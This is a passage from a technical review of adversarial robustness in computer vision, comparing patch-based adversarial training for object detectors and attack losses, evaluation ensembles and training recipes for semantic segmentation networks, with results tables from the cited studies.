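| DN-DETR, clothing (AdvTexture) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.8 |

Training on small changes helped Faster R-CNN against both attacks, but it made FCOS much easier to fool with a patch and left DN-DETR with no defence against the clothing. FCOS without this training may be weaker than its score of 53.9 suggests, since a better attack could lower any of these scores. Still, a detector's robustness to small changes did not predict its robustness to patches.

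### How patch training works

Patch training keeps the min-max objective and adds the mask:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta \odot M\|_\infty \le \beta} L_{det}(\theta,\, x + \delta \odot M,\, y)\Big]$$

The budget β is large but applies only inside the mask. The defender has to decide where the patches go, and searching for the most damaging position would require extra passes through the network for every object in the picture. PBCAT avoids the search in four steps:

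- It places a square at a random position inside each object's box, with a 50% chance per object. A fixed position would let the detector work out the box from the patch.
- It divides the square into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half where the loss has the largest gradients.
- It changes the pixels there by up to 64/255, and every pixel in the picture by up to 4/255.
- It updates both changes and the detector's weights from the same backward pass, as in Free adversarial training.

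If an object's box is 300 by 400 pixels, the square is about 141 pixels wide and covers a sixth of the box. After the selection, the strong changes cover about a twelfth of the box.

The faint change to the whole picture was essential. Trained with square patches alone, Faster R-CNN scored 35.4 against the patch attack, slightly below the undefended detector. Adding the faint change raised the score to 72.8, and selecting the smaller squares by gradient raised it to 77.6. In a version with 16 smaller squares, doubling the training patch's width lowered the score from 78.3 to 63.4 against patches and from 50.8 to 24.6 against AdvTexture clothing. Li and colleagues suspect that a very large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from it.

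Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for adversarial training on small changes alone. Accuracy on clean pictures of people fell only slightly, from 96.2 AP50 for the undefended detector to 95.4.

Most other patch defences try to find and erase the patch, or to suppress its effect inside the network. The best of ten such defences in the same test scored 64.4 against patches, compared with 56.1 for training on small changes, but none of the ten scored above 6.0 against the clothing.

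All of these scores come from digital attacks. The physical evidence for PBCAT is four videos of people in adversarial clothing, in which the trained detector found the wearer in most frames. The clothing came from two earlier studies, so it wasn't designed to fool PBCAT. Good digital results may not carry over to printed patches, because the camera can weaken a defence as well as an attack. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD, one of the best patch-removal methods in digital tests, fell behind many others on printed patches because it mistook people for patches. This counts against Li and colleagues' argument that digital tests are enough because printing and lighting only weaken an attack.

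### Training against a fixed stock of patches

PBCAT keeps updating its patches while the detector trains. A simpler procedure optimises a few patches in advance, pastes them onto objects in the training pictures and retrains the detector with the correct labels. The detector may then learn to resist only those patches. Zheng and colleagues saw this with Ad-YOLO, a defence that trains a detector to recognise patches as well as people. Ad-YOLO scored 8.2 AP50 against a type of adversarial T-shirt absent from its training data. Retraining it on a much more varied collection of patches, still without that T-shirt, raised the score to 37.5.

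Producing many different patches takes a lot of computation if each one must be optimised separately. To avoid this, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023) used principal component analysis in *Eigenpatches* to find the main patterns in which 375 finished patches differ. Weighted sums of these patterns still fooled YOLOv7, so a defender can produce new patches by choosing new weights. *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (2024) extends the idea to other ways of learning a space of patches and uses patches sampled from it in adversarial training.

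The procedure can also be repeated over several rounds. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), Bayer, Becker and colleagues optimised a patch against YOLOv10, trained the detector on it, then optimised a new patch against the hardened detector, and so on. During training, each person in the COCO pictures had a 25% chance of carrying a patch. If patches were too common, the detector might treat them as part of a person and report people wherever a patch appeared.

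They compared four versions of the procedure, making one or three new patches per round and either keeping or discarding the patches from earlier rounds. For testing, they made four more patches per round that were not used in training and pasted them onto about half of the people. They used plain grey squares of the same size as a control, because anything that covers part of a person makes detection harder.

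On COCO's stricter AP measure, scaled here from 0 to 1, the undefended detector scored 0.59 for people on clean pictures and 0.52 on pictures with grey squares. Adversarial training hardly changed the clean score, which stayed at 0.58 or 0.59. In the simplest version, which used one new patch per round and no old ones, adversarial patches lowered AP by an average of 0.10 more than grey squares did, and by 0.16 more at worst. The drop was probably larger for people carrying a patch, since the score also counts people without one.

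Training on three new patches per round made the detectors more robust to the newest patches but less robust to previous ones. Keeping all the old patches in training prevented this. Detectors from later rounds were generally more robust, but newer patches still lowered their scores more than grey squares did. Bayer and colleagues concluded that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently against patches. Some later patches also did more damage to 21 undefended YOLO detectors than first-round patches did, so hardening one detector can produce stronger attacks on others.

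The result applies most clearly to this procedure. Each detector trained for 100 epochs on fixed patches, whereas ordinary adversarial training updates its attack as the weights change. The detectors also lacked robust backbones, which Li and colleagues consider necessary and which nobody has published for the YOLO models. The study was entirely digital and covered only people. More rounds would have been slow because each patch took about 3.5 hours to optimise.

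### Random patches when labelled pictures are scarce

Aerial cameras pose a further problem because each site needs its own labelled pictures and may have only a few hundred. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a YOLOv3 car detector on 780 pictures from a street camera. They also tried adversarial training, but left out its scores because it was very unstable and performed badly.

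ARMOR replaces the optimised patches with squares of random pixels, so it isn't adversarial training in the strict sense. The detector trains first on ordinary pictures, then on pictures where everything outside the cars' boxes is black and every car carries a random patch, and finally with the original backgrounds mixed in. Without this last phase, the detector learns that anything not black is a car.

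The main measure is the detector's average confidence that a car is present, with 0.50 as the usual threshold for reporting one. The attacker puts a patch on the car's roof, optimised against either the undefended detector (a transfer patch) or the defended one (a defence-aware patch):

| Training, with digital patches | Clean confidence | Transfer patch | Defence-aware patch | AP, defence-aware patch |
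|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Plus random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Plus black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Plus the mixed phase (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Black backgrounds increased confidence under attack the most, but they also caused false alarms, which the mixed phase removed. Four other defences, including patch removal and image compression, were built on the fine-tuned detector and reached at most 0.30 against patches optimised for that detector.

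The advantage looks smaller in the last column. Under the defence-aware patch, the fine-tuned detector still had an average precision of 0.95, so it ranked nearly all the cars above everything else. With a much lower threshold, it would have detected most of them in these 63 test pictures. But an operator would have to choose that threshold before knowing about the attack, and it could cause false alarms elsewhere.

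Wang and colleagues say that ARMOR reduces robust overfitting, but they use the term for the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. That loss is small here. The term usually means that robustness on unseen images peaks and then declines during training, which they don't measure.

They also tried variants of the defence-aware attack, and the strongest, which started from random pixels, lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, just under the threshold. For the physical test, they printed the transfer patch and stuck it on a real car. Average confidence was 0.01 for the undefended detector, 0.38 after fine-tuning and 0.75 with ARMOR. A second physical test used palm-sized toy cars moving fast enough to blur. ARMOR scored 0.59 with the patch. Without it, ARMOR scored only 0.65, while the fine-tuned detector scored 0.95. Neither physical test used a patch designed to defeat ARMOR.

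### Training on the wrong class or the wrong kind of patch

A defender also has to guess which objects an attacker will target. Wu and colleagues trained one YOLO detector on patched stop signs and another on patched people, as baselines for their own defence, AdROD, which trains only on clean pictures. For each video frame, a second network uses random numbers to generate slightly different versions of the detector, and AdROD combines their detections. An attacker therefore can't know in advance which versions a patch must fool.

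In the digital tests, Wu and colleagues optimised the patches against the undefended detector. The table gives the share of pictures in which the attack succeeded, as a range over several patch types:

| Attacked object | Undefended | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 38–85% | 9–19% | 15–22% |
| Person | 59–69% | 65–68% | 9–17% |
| Traffic light | 44–73% | 23–48% | 10–20% |
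| Car | 87–91% | 50–61% | 25–29% |

On stop signs, adversarial training was slightly better than AdROD. The protection carried over only partly to traffic lights and cars, and not at all to people. The detector trained on solid stop-sign patches did worse than AdROD when a faint, semi-transparent pattern covered the whole stop sign. At more than 30% opacity, the pattern impaired every detector. Each adversarially trained baseline was trained on a single class, whereas PBCAT trains on all 80 COCO classes. Wu and colleagues didn't test training that broad.

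When the attacker knew everything about AdROD except its random numbers, the success rate on stop signs rose only from 19.5% to 25.7%. That may overstate AdROD's robustness. Optimising a patch against ten generated detectors instead of two should approximate the real defence better, but it made the patch weaker, even against the undefended detector. More thorough optimisation might produce a stronger attack.

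Unlike AdROD, adversarial training adds no computation once the detector is running. AdROD with ten versions runs at 5.4 frames per second on a small onboard computer, compared with 66.9 for the plain detector. A variant that starts the extra versions only when a tracked object suddenly vanishes runs at 13.9 frames per second during an attack. Both kinds of defence lower AP50 on clean pictures by about two points.

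The physical test with the printed stop-sign patch gave similar results. AdROD failed in 2.5% of frames and its faster variant in 5.8%. The detector adversarially trained on stop signs did about as well, and the one trained on people did much worse. In a separate vehicle security challenge, with another camera and new printed patches, the two AdROD variants failed in 22% to 35% of frames, compared with 72% to 76% for the undefended detector. Wu and colleagues reported no results for the adversarially trained detectors in that challenge.

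## Why did the first robust segmentation networks fail under stronger attacks?

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, sky or person, to every pixel of a picture. In 2020 researchers began training segmentation networks against small changes to every pixel. They reported that these networks lost almost no accuracy on unaltered pictures and kept much of it under attack. Later tests with stronger attacks reduced the same networks' accuracy to almost zero. The original tests had used short attacks designed for image classifiers, where the attacker needs only one wrong decision per picture.

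### One decision per pixel

A segmentation network outputs a probability for every class at each pixel and predicts the most probable class. The early work on defences used the PSPNet and DeepLabv3 architectures, both with a ResNet-50 backbone.

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right class. It can flatter a useless network. In the segmentation version of PASCAL VOC, about 74% of the pixels are background, so a network that answers "background" everywhere is 74% accurate. Most papers therefore also report the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class s, the evaluator counts pixels over all test pictures together:

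$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s}$$

TP counts the pixels of class s that the network labels correctly, FP the pixels of other classes that it labels as s, and FN the pixels of class s that it misses. The mIoU is the average IoU over the classes. The network that labels every pixel as background has an IoU of 74% on background and zero on the 20 object classes, so its mIoU is 3.5%.

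The attacker tries to make the network misclassify as many pixels as possible with a single perturbation. A 473 × 473 image, a common size in these tests, has nearly 224,000 pixels to misclassify. The pixels' classifications also depend on each other, because a change that flips one pixel's class can make a neighbouring pixel correct again.

### Why cross-entropy is a poor guide for the attacker

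PGD normally maximises the cross-entropy loss, which for one pixel is −ln p, where p is the probability of the true class y. The network computes its probabilities from raw scores u, one per class, and the gradient of the loss with respect to these scores is simple:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y], \qquad \|\nabla_u L\|_2^2 = (1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k^2$$

With two classes, the wrong class has probability 1 − p, so the length of the gradient is √2 × (1 − p). A correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9 has a gradient length of about 0.14, while a pixel that is already badly wrong, with p = 0.01, has a gradient length of 1.40. With more classes, the exact value depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) derived upper and lower bounds for that case in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation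 Models*, and both bounds grow as p falls.

The attack adds up the gradients of all pixels before it takes a step. Suppose one pixel is already misclassified, with probability p = 0.01 for its true class, and another is correctly classified, with p = 0.9. If their scores are equally sensitive to the input, the misclassified pixel has about ten times as much influence on the direction of the step. That influence is wasted, because lowering its p from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the loss by 2.3 but changes no label, while lowering the other pixel's p from 0.9 to 0.4 raises the loss by only 0.8 and flips the label. This problem doesn't arise in image classification, where the attack succeeds as soon as the image's single label is wrong.

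### Giving the pixels other weights

The remedies all multiply each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by a weight. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) separates the pixels the network currently classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. At step t of T, misclassified pixels have weight λ = (t − 1)/(2T) and correctly classified pixels have weight 1 − λ. The attack therefore ignores misclassified pixels at first and weights both groups almost equally by the end. Keeping λ at zero throughout works less well because the ignored pixels can become correctly classified again.

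Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) objected in *CosPGD* that this split between correct and incorrect pixels ignores how right or wrong each prediction is, and that it can't apply to tasks such as motion estimation, where no prediction is simply correct. Their attack multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the true label. The weight falls smoothly from one to zero as the prediction moves away from the truth.

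Croce and colleagues proposed two other losses. Masked cross-entropy ignores misclassified pixels, with the risk that some become correctly classified again. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, and has an upper limit. Its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient times ½ p ln((1 + p)/p), where p is the predicted probability of the true class. This factor shrinks to zero as p approaches zero, so the most badly misclassified pixels contribute little to the gradient.

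The two-class example shows the effect on three pixels. Each number is the length of the pixel's gradient, with CosPGD's cosine treated as a fixed weight. Only comparisons within a row matter, because the attack uses just the sign of the summed gradient.

| Attack loss | Right, p = 0.9 | Just wrong, p = 0.4 | Badly wrong, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0.85 | 1.40 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
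| SegPGD, halfway | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| CosPGD | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

CosPGD and the Jensen-Shannon loss focus on pixels near the decision boundary, including those that have only just become wrong and could easily become correct again. In SegPGD, by contrast, badly wrong pixels dominate again before a fifth of the attack is complete.

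Agnihotri and colleagues reported that CosPGD beats SegPGD by a wide margin. But when Croce and colleagues ran both attacks for 300 steps, SegPGD reduced pixel accuracy more in all 18 combinations of network and budget. They had to implement both attacks themselves, though they consulted the creators of CosPGD.

### The first defences and their claims

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020), in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, made the first thorough attempt at adversarial training for this task. They trained on batches of half clean and half attacked images so that the network would do well on both. The attack used in training took three steps at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

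The training method DDC-AT adds two temporary branches to the network. For each pixel in a clean image, the method checks whether attacking the image changes the predicted class. Pixels that keep their class train the main branch, while those that change class train an auxiliary branch at first. A third branch learns to predict which pixels will change class. The main branch also trains on all attacked pixels. As training continues, fewer clean pixels change class under attack, so the main branch eventually trains on nearly all of them. The finished network uses only the main branch, so it runs as fast as an ordinary one.

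On VOC, PSPNet trained with DDC-AT scored 76.0 mIoU on clean images, less than a point below the undefended network. Under a six-step attack it scored 33.8, compared with 27.9 for plain adversarial training and 5.4 for no defence. The scores changed by at most 2.5 points when Xu and colleagues used 10 and 20 steps, and they concluded that the attack had converged.

When Gu and colleagues tested the published DDC-AT networks, the attack did not converge, and the score kept falling as they added steps, reaching 10.5 after 100. They then trained their own networks with SegPGD as the inner attack, again on half-clean batches. The benefit over training with PGD was uneven. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with 19 classes, using SegPGD instead of PGD with three attack steps during training raised the PSPNet's mIoU under 100 steps of PGD from 4.0 to 13.0. With seven steps, the increase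 was only from 22.8 to 23.1. On VOC, the best PSPNet reached 19.2 under attack and 74.5 on clean images.

### SEA, a stronger test

Croce and colleagues built a test for segmentation that resembles AutoAttack. Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs three attacks of 300 steps each on every picture. One uses the Jensen-Shannon loss and one uses masked cross-entropy, both aimed at pixel accuracy. The remaining attack is aimed at mIoU, which an attacker can't optimise picture by picture because the counts run over the whole test set. It therefore works on an upper bound. Removing the false positives from the denominator can only raise the score, so

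$$\mathrm{mIoU} \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K} \frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

where K is the number of classes and N_s the number of pixels that belong to class s. This sum splits into separate contributions from each picture. The attack lowers it by dividing each pixel's masked loss by the size of its class, estimated from the training pictures, so that a pixel of a rare class counts for more.

All three attacks in SEA start with a budget larger than the real one, because early experiments showed that an attack kept within the real budget could get stuck, whatever its loss. Each attack runs for 90 steps at twice the real budget, 90 at one and a half times, and 120 at the real budget, pulling the perturbation back each time the limit shrinks. For the same total number of steps, this lowered accuracy more than a constant budget did in almost every case, and far more than restarting the attack from new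 random points.

The final score combines the three attacks. For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps whichever attack did the most damage to each picture. No such shortcut exists for mIoU, because the best choice for one picture depends on the choices for all the others, and VOC's 1,449 validation pictures allow 3^1449 combinations. SEA searches greedily instead:

- It starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the whole set.
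- It goes through the pictures in random order and swaps in another attack wherever that lowers the overall mIoU.
- It repeats the round until nothing improves, which usually takes five to ten rounds and little computation.

Against DDC-AT, the successive tests give a clear sequence:

| Test of the DDC-AT PSPNet on VOC | Budget | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | none | 76.0 |
| 6 steps, by Xu and colleagues | 8/255 | 33.8 |
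| PGD with 20 steps, by Gu and colleagues | 8/255 | 19.0 |
| PGD with 100 steps, by Gu and colleagues | 8/255 | 10.5 |
| SegPGD with 300 steps, by Croce and colleagues | 8/255 | 1.3 |
| SEA | 8/255 | 0.0 |
| SEA | 2/255 | 0.1 |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of that used in training, SEA reduced the network's pixel accuracy to 0.2%. SegPGD alone reduced it to 3.9%, so SEA's new losses weren't needed to show that the network was vulnerable. Croce and colleagues ran SegPGD with three times as many steps as Gu and colleagues used for PGD, and at 8/255 each step was half as long. Smaller steps had also revealed that the detector RobustDet was vulnerable, but for the segmentation network nobody has separated their effect from that of the extra steps and the different loss.

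SEA's advantage appears on networks that do resist attacks. Croce and colleagues tested one that they had trained at 4/255, starting from a robust backbone. At that budget, SegPGD reduces pixel accuracy to 88.7% and SEA to 88.6%. At 12/255, SegPGD reduces pixel accuracy to 45.3% and mIoU to 15.8, while SEA reduces them to 28.1% and 5.5. Using SegPGD alone would therefore overestimate the network's robustness much more at 12/255 than at 4/255.

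### What half-clean batches do

While Croce and colleagues were developing SEA, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested DDC-AT independently on Cityscapes. One of their attacks, CIRA+, raises the cross-entropy loss and at the same time pushes the backbone's features in a random direction. They compared DDC-AT with two networks trained on ordinary three-step PGD, one with half-clean batches and one with only attacked pictures:

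| mIoU of PSPNet on Cityscapes | Clean | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps | Worst case per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 71.7 | 28.7 | 14.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD training, half-clean batches | 69.0 | 25.8 | 14.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| PGD training, attacked pictures only | 42.5 | 19.0 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 10.1 |

Under PGD alone, even with 120 steps, the networks trained on half-clean batches look more robust than the others, but under CIRA+ they look less robust. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that half-clean batches teach the network to mask its gradients in a way that disrupts PGD in particular. Their hypothesis is also supported by an attack that looks for the smallest sufficient perturbation, which often failed on the half-clean networks but succeeded on the more robust ones.

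A larger study followed. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks on 22 adversarially trained networks at 8/255 and kept the worst result for each picture. The ten included an earlier version of SEA with four losses. Gu and colleagues had not released their networks, so the study trained new ones with their code. For PGD and SegPGD alike, it compared half-clean batches with batches of attacked pictures only. Each cell gives the clean score and the score under attack:

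| PSPNet | Normal training | PGD, half-clean | PGD, attacked only | SegPGD, half-clean | SegPGD, attacked only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, pixel accuracy | 93.1 / 0.0 | 92.5 / 0.0 | 83.8 / 51.5 | 91.8 / 0.0 | 83.3 / 69.8 |
| Cityscapes, mIoU | 66.3 / 0.0 | 61.9 / 0.0 | 32.7 / 16.4 | 59.7 / 0.0 | 31.2 / 20.3 |
| VOC, pixel accuracy | 91.9 / 0.0 | 91.2 / 0.5 | 79.3 / 39.3 | 88.2 / 0.2 | 79.1 / 46.2 |
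| VOC, mIoU | 68.9 / 0.0 | 66.7 / 0.1 | 24.3 / 5.4 | 51.6 / 0.0 | 23.3 / 5.9 |

Every network trained on batches that were half clean images, including all the DDC-AT ones, fell to about zero under the stronger attacks. The training settings were otherwise the same, so the clean half of the batch must be responsible, whatever the mechanism. On Cityscapes, training with SegPGD works better than training with PGD, but only when every image in the batch is adversarial.

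In the same study, the strongest single attack on a DeepLabv3 trained only on SegPGD images used plain cross-entropy with a different optimiser, Adam, which adapts the step size. On the corresponding PGD-trained network, the Jensen-Shannon loss did best. Cross-entropy can evidently overcome much of its disadvantage with 200 steps and a good optimiser. The disadvantage matters more in short attacks, which the first defences used for both training and testing.

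All ten attacks use gradients, as do the three in the current SEA. Unlike AutoAttack, SEA has no black-box attack, which wouldn't need gradients. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA may overestimate the robustness of defences that mask their gradients. They add that masking is rarely a problem after adversarial training, which is hard to reconcile with Halmosi and Jelasity's suspicion about half-clean batches. The lack of a black-box attack doesn't matter for the networks in the table, since gradient attacks broke them anyway, but a future network that scores well under SEA would also need to be tested with one.

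### The price in clean accuracy

These networks lost at least half of their clean mIoU when trained only on attacked pictures. On VOC, the pixel accuracy of 79% understates the damage, because labeling every pixel "background" would give 74%. The SegPGD network correctly labeled 38% of object pixels in clean pictures and 9% under attack. Halmosi and Jelasity infer from this pattern, as a rule of thumb, that a segmentation network with a high clean score is less likely to be truly robust.

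The network that Croce and colleagues initialized with a robust backbone seems to be an exception to the rule. In the 2024 study it scored 72.1 mIoU on clean VOC pictures, nearly the same as a normally trained network of the same design, and 32.8 under attack. Halmosi and colleagues argue that the usual mIoU hides a weakness. Because it pools the pixels of all pictures, large objects dominate it, and a network can score well even if small objects disappear from its output. They therefore also computed the mIoU for each picture and averaged the results. By this measure the network scores 74.1 on clean pictures and 13.2 under attack. In their examples, the attacks remove small birds from the output completely but leave much of a large one.

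Even so, the comparison favours the robust backbone. The PSPNet trained only on SegPGD pictures has almost the same per-picture score under attack, 13.3, but just 36.1 on clean pictures. The two networks differ in architecture and training, so the backbone may not explain the whole difference. But a segmentation network can evidently be that robust without losing half of its clean accuracy.

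## What does it take to train a segmentation network that withstands strong attacks?

The robust network that kept most of its clean accuracy was trained with a recipe that Croce and colleagues call PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust adversarial training). PIR-AT differs from earlier attempts mainly in that its backbone comes from a classifier already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The decoder, which turns the backbone's features into a class for every pixel, starts from random weights. The whole network then trains against PGD with two or five steps at a budget of 4/255, the usual budget for training robust ImageNet classifiers.

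The inner attack maximises plain cross-entropy, even though Croce and colleagues had shown that this loss works poorly for attacking segmentation networks. They also tried their own attack losses in training and saw no improvement. Their explanation is that the Jensen-Shannon loss works well for attacks because it ignores badly misclassified pixels, but a network in training most needs to correct those pixels.

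That argument concerns the loss that the weights minimise. A different loss could still work better for the inner attack while the weights are trained with cross-entropy, and Croce and colleagues don't separate the two cases. On Cityscapes, Halmosi and colleagues got more robust networks by replacing PGD with SegPGD as the inner attack.

### What the robust backbone saves

Croce and colleagues trained the same network on PASCAL VOC, starting from both kinds of backbone. The network combines a ConvNeXt-T backbone with UPerNet, a decoder that merges features from several scales. Each pair of numbers in the table gives pixel accuracy and mIoU, and the scores under attack come from SEA. The fourth column is the number of epochs multiplied by k + 1, the number of passes needed for k attack steps and one weight update.

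| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Passes per picture | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 50 | 150 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| Normal | 2 | 300 | 900 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Normal | 5 | 50 | 300 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
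| Normal | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

After 50 epochs of training with two attack steps, a network that starts from the robust backbone has 86.7% pixel accuracy under attacks of size 4/255, compared with 2.6% for one that starts from the normal backbone. Training from the normal backbone takes 300 epochs to reach 86.5%. That is 900 passes per picture instead of 150, so starting from the robust backbone uses one sixth of the computation.

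Training from the normal backbone with five attack steps for 50 epochs also reaches 86.7%, and it does better at 8/255. It takes 300 passes, so the robust backbone saves only half of the computation at this level of robustness. Reaching 88.6% takes 300 passes from the robust backbone and 1,800 from the normal one, which is again a sixfold saving. Croce and colleagues tested nothing between 50 and 300 epochs on VOC, though, so fewer than 1,800 passes from the normal backbone might have been enough.

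These counts leave out the adversarial pre-training on ImageNet. As with detectors, that stage requires no extra compute for anyone who can use a published backbone. It can also be fairly short. For a larger network with a ConvNeXt-S backbone, Croce and colleagues started from a classifier trained on ImageNet for 50 epochs with two attack steps, and the resulting segmentation network was slightly more robust than the ConvNeXt-T network at 4/255.

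The failure in the first row is surprising, because two attack steps and 50 epochs are enough to train a robust classifier on ImageNet. A plausible explanation is that VOC has only 8,498 training pictures in this setup, so 50 epochs give the backbone too little training to become robust from scratch. The same two-step attack worked when training lasted six times as long. Half-clean batches, which ruined the earlier segmentation networks, are probably not the cause, because Croce and colleagues trained their PSPNet on attacked pictures only and seem to have done the same here.

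### Clean accuracy and mIoU

On VOC, PIR-AT barely lowers accuracy on clean images. A normally trained network scores 77.2 mIoU, while the same design trained with five-step PIR-AT scores 75.2 or 75.9 (Croce and colleagues report both figures). The drop was larger for the older PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone. With PIR-AT it scored 68.9 on clean images, about seven points below the DDC-AT version, which had no real robustness.

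That PSPNet also helps show whether the robust backbone or the newer architecture preserves clean accuracy. Halmosi and colleagues had trained the same architecture only on SegPGD images, without a robust backbone, and it scored 23.3 mIoU on clean VOC images and 5.9 under attack at 8/255. The PIR-AT version scored nearly three times as high on clean images and 11.2 under SEA at 8/255. The comparison isn't exact because the training budgets and final attacks differ, but the architecture can't explain the gap.

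ADE20K is a harder collection of everyday scenes, with 151 classes when the background counts as one. Croce and colleagues believe that theirs were the first robust networks for it. The table again gives pixel accuracy and mIoU for UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T, under SEA:

| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 128 | 73.4 / 36.4 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
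| Robust | 2 | 128 | 72.0 / 34.7 | 45.9 / 15.1 | 5.9 / 1.9 |
| Normal | 5 | 128 | 68.0 / 26.1 | 52.2 / 12.8 | 24.6 / 3.3 |
| Robust | 5 | 32 | 68.8 / 25.2 | 56.2 / 13.7 | 30.6 / 5.0 |
| Robust | 5 | 128 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 26.4 / 4.9 |

Robustness reduces clean accuracy more here. The network in the first row has no robustness, so it can stand in for a normally trained one. Five-step PIR-AT scores 4.7 points lower than that network in clean mIoU, a drop of about an eighth. The shorter, 32-epoch PIR-AT run is more robust than the 128-epoch run from a normal backbone and takes a quarter of the computation. But its clean mIoU is 6.5 points below that of the full-length PIR-AT run, so the extra epochs are useful.

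Pixel accuracy overstates how well these networks perform under attack. The full-length PIR-AT network classifies 55.5% of pixels correctly at 4/255, but its mIoU is only 17.2. If an attack erases a class that covers 0.1% of the pixels, pixel accuracy falls by about 0.1 points at most, while mIoU can fall by up to 0.66 points because it weights all 151 classes equally. The gap suggests that the network loses many rare classes under attack. On VOC, which has 21 classes including a very common background, mIoU at 4/255 is still 64.9.

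A more robust backbone doesn't always make a more robust segmentation network. Segmenter, a transformer design with a ViT-S backbone, has fewer than half as many parameters as the UPerNet model, and its backbone is less robust on ImageNet (44.4% against 49.5% at 4/255). After PIR-AT on ADE20K, Segmenter's pixel accuracy is almost the same as UPerNet's at 4/255 (55.3%) and higher at 8/255 (33.3% against 26.4%), but its mIoU at 4/255 is lower (14.9).

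PIR-AT's robustness also drops quickly when attacks exceed the perturbation budget used in training. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares PIR-AT with earlier defences, concludes that segmentation still needs significant improvement before it is reliable under attack.

### EroSeg-AT and the search for a better inner attack

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, kept ordinary backbones and changed the inner attack. They argue that a segmentation network uses the surroundings of each pixel to correct errors, so an attack should begin with the pixels that are easiest to flip and spread from there. Their attack, EroSeg, measures a pixel's confidence as the highest probability that the network gives to any class. At each step t, it works only on pixels that are still correctly classified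 and have a confidence below a threshold:

$$\tau_t = 1 - (1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}$$

With EroSeg's settings, τ₀ = 0.8 and β = 0.8, the threshold is 0.91 at the first step, 0.96 at the second and 0.98 at the third. A pixel with confidence 0.85 is therefore a target from the first step, and one with confidence 0.97 becomes a target at the third. EroSeg also gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3, because attacks on object pixels alone had done more damage than attacks on the whole picture.

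Training with this attack is EroSeg-AT. Song and colleagues compared it with several other inner attacks, including RP-PGD, an earlier method that concentrates on object regions and their boundaries. The table gives mIoU on clean pictures, under 10 steps of PGD and under 20 steps, all at 8/255, for networks trained with seven attack steps:

| Inner attack in training | DeepLabv3, VOC | DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | PSPNet, VOC | PSPNet, Cityscapes |
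|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 / 8.6 / 5.5 | 60.1 / 4.0 / 1.5 | 72.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 59.2 / 6.1 / 2.8 |
| PGD | 65.8 / 38.0 / 25.1 | 46.7 / 30.6 / 21.9 | 56.2 / 28.4 / 18.0 | 49.6 / 29.6 / 20.7 |
| RP-PGD | 69.3 / 39.1 / 26.0 | 50.5 / 32.8 / 24.6 | 62.3 / 30.5 / 20.1 | 50.0 / 30.1 / 20.9 |
| EroSeg | 71.5 / 39.9 / 26.6 | 50.9 / 33.1 / 25.4 | 63.3 / 32.7 / 21.9 | 51.6 / 31.6 / 21.4 |

EroSeg-AT scores highest in every column, but under 20-step attacks it beats RP-PGD by only 0.5 to 1.8 points and PGD training by 0.7 to 3.9. Its clean scores are 2 to 7 points higher than with PGD training.

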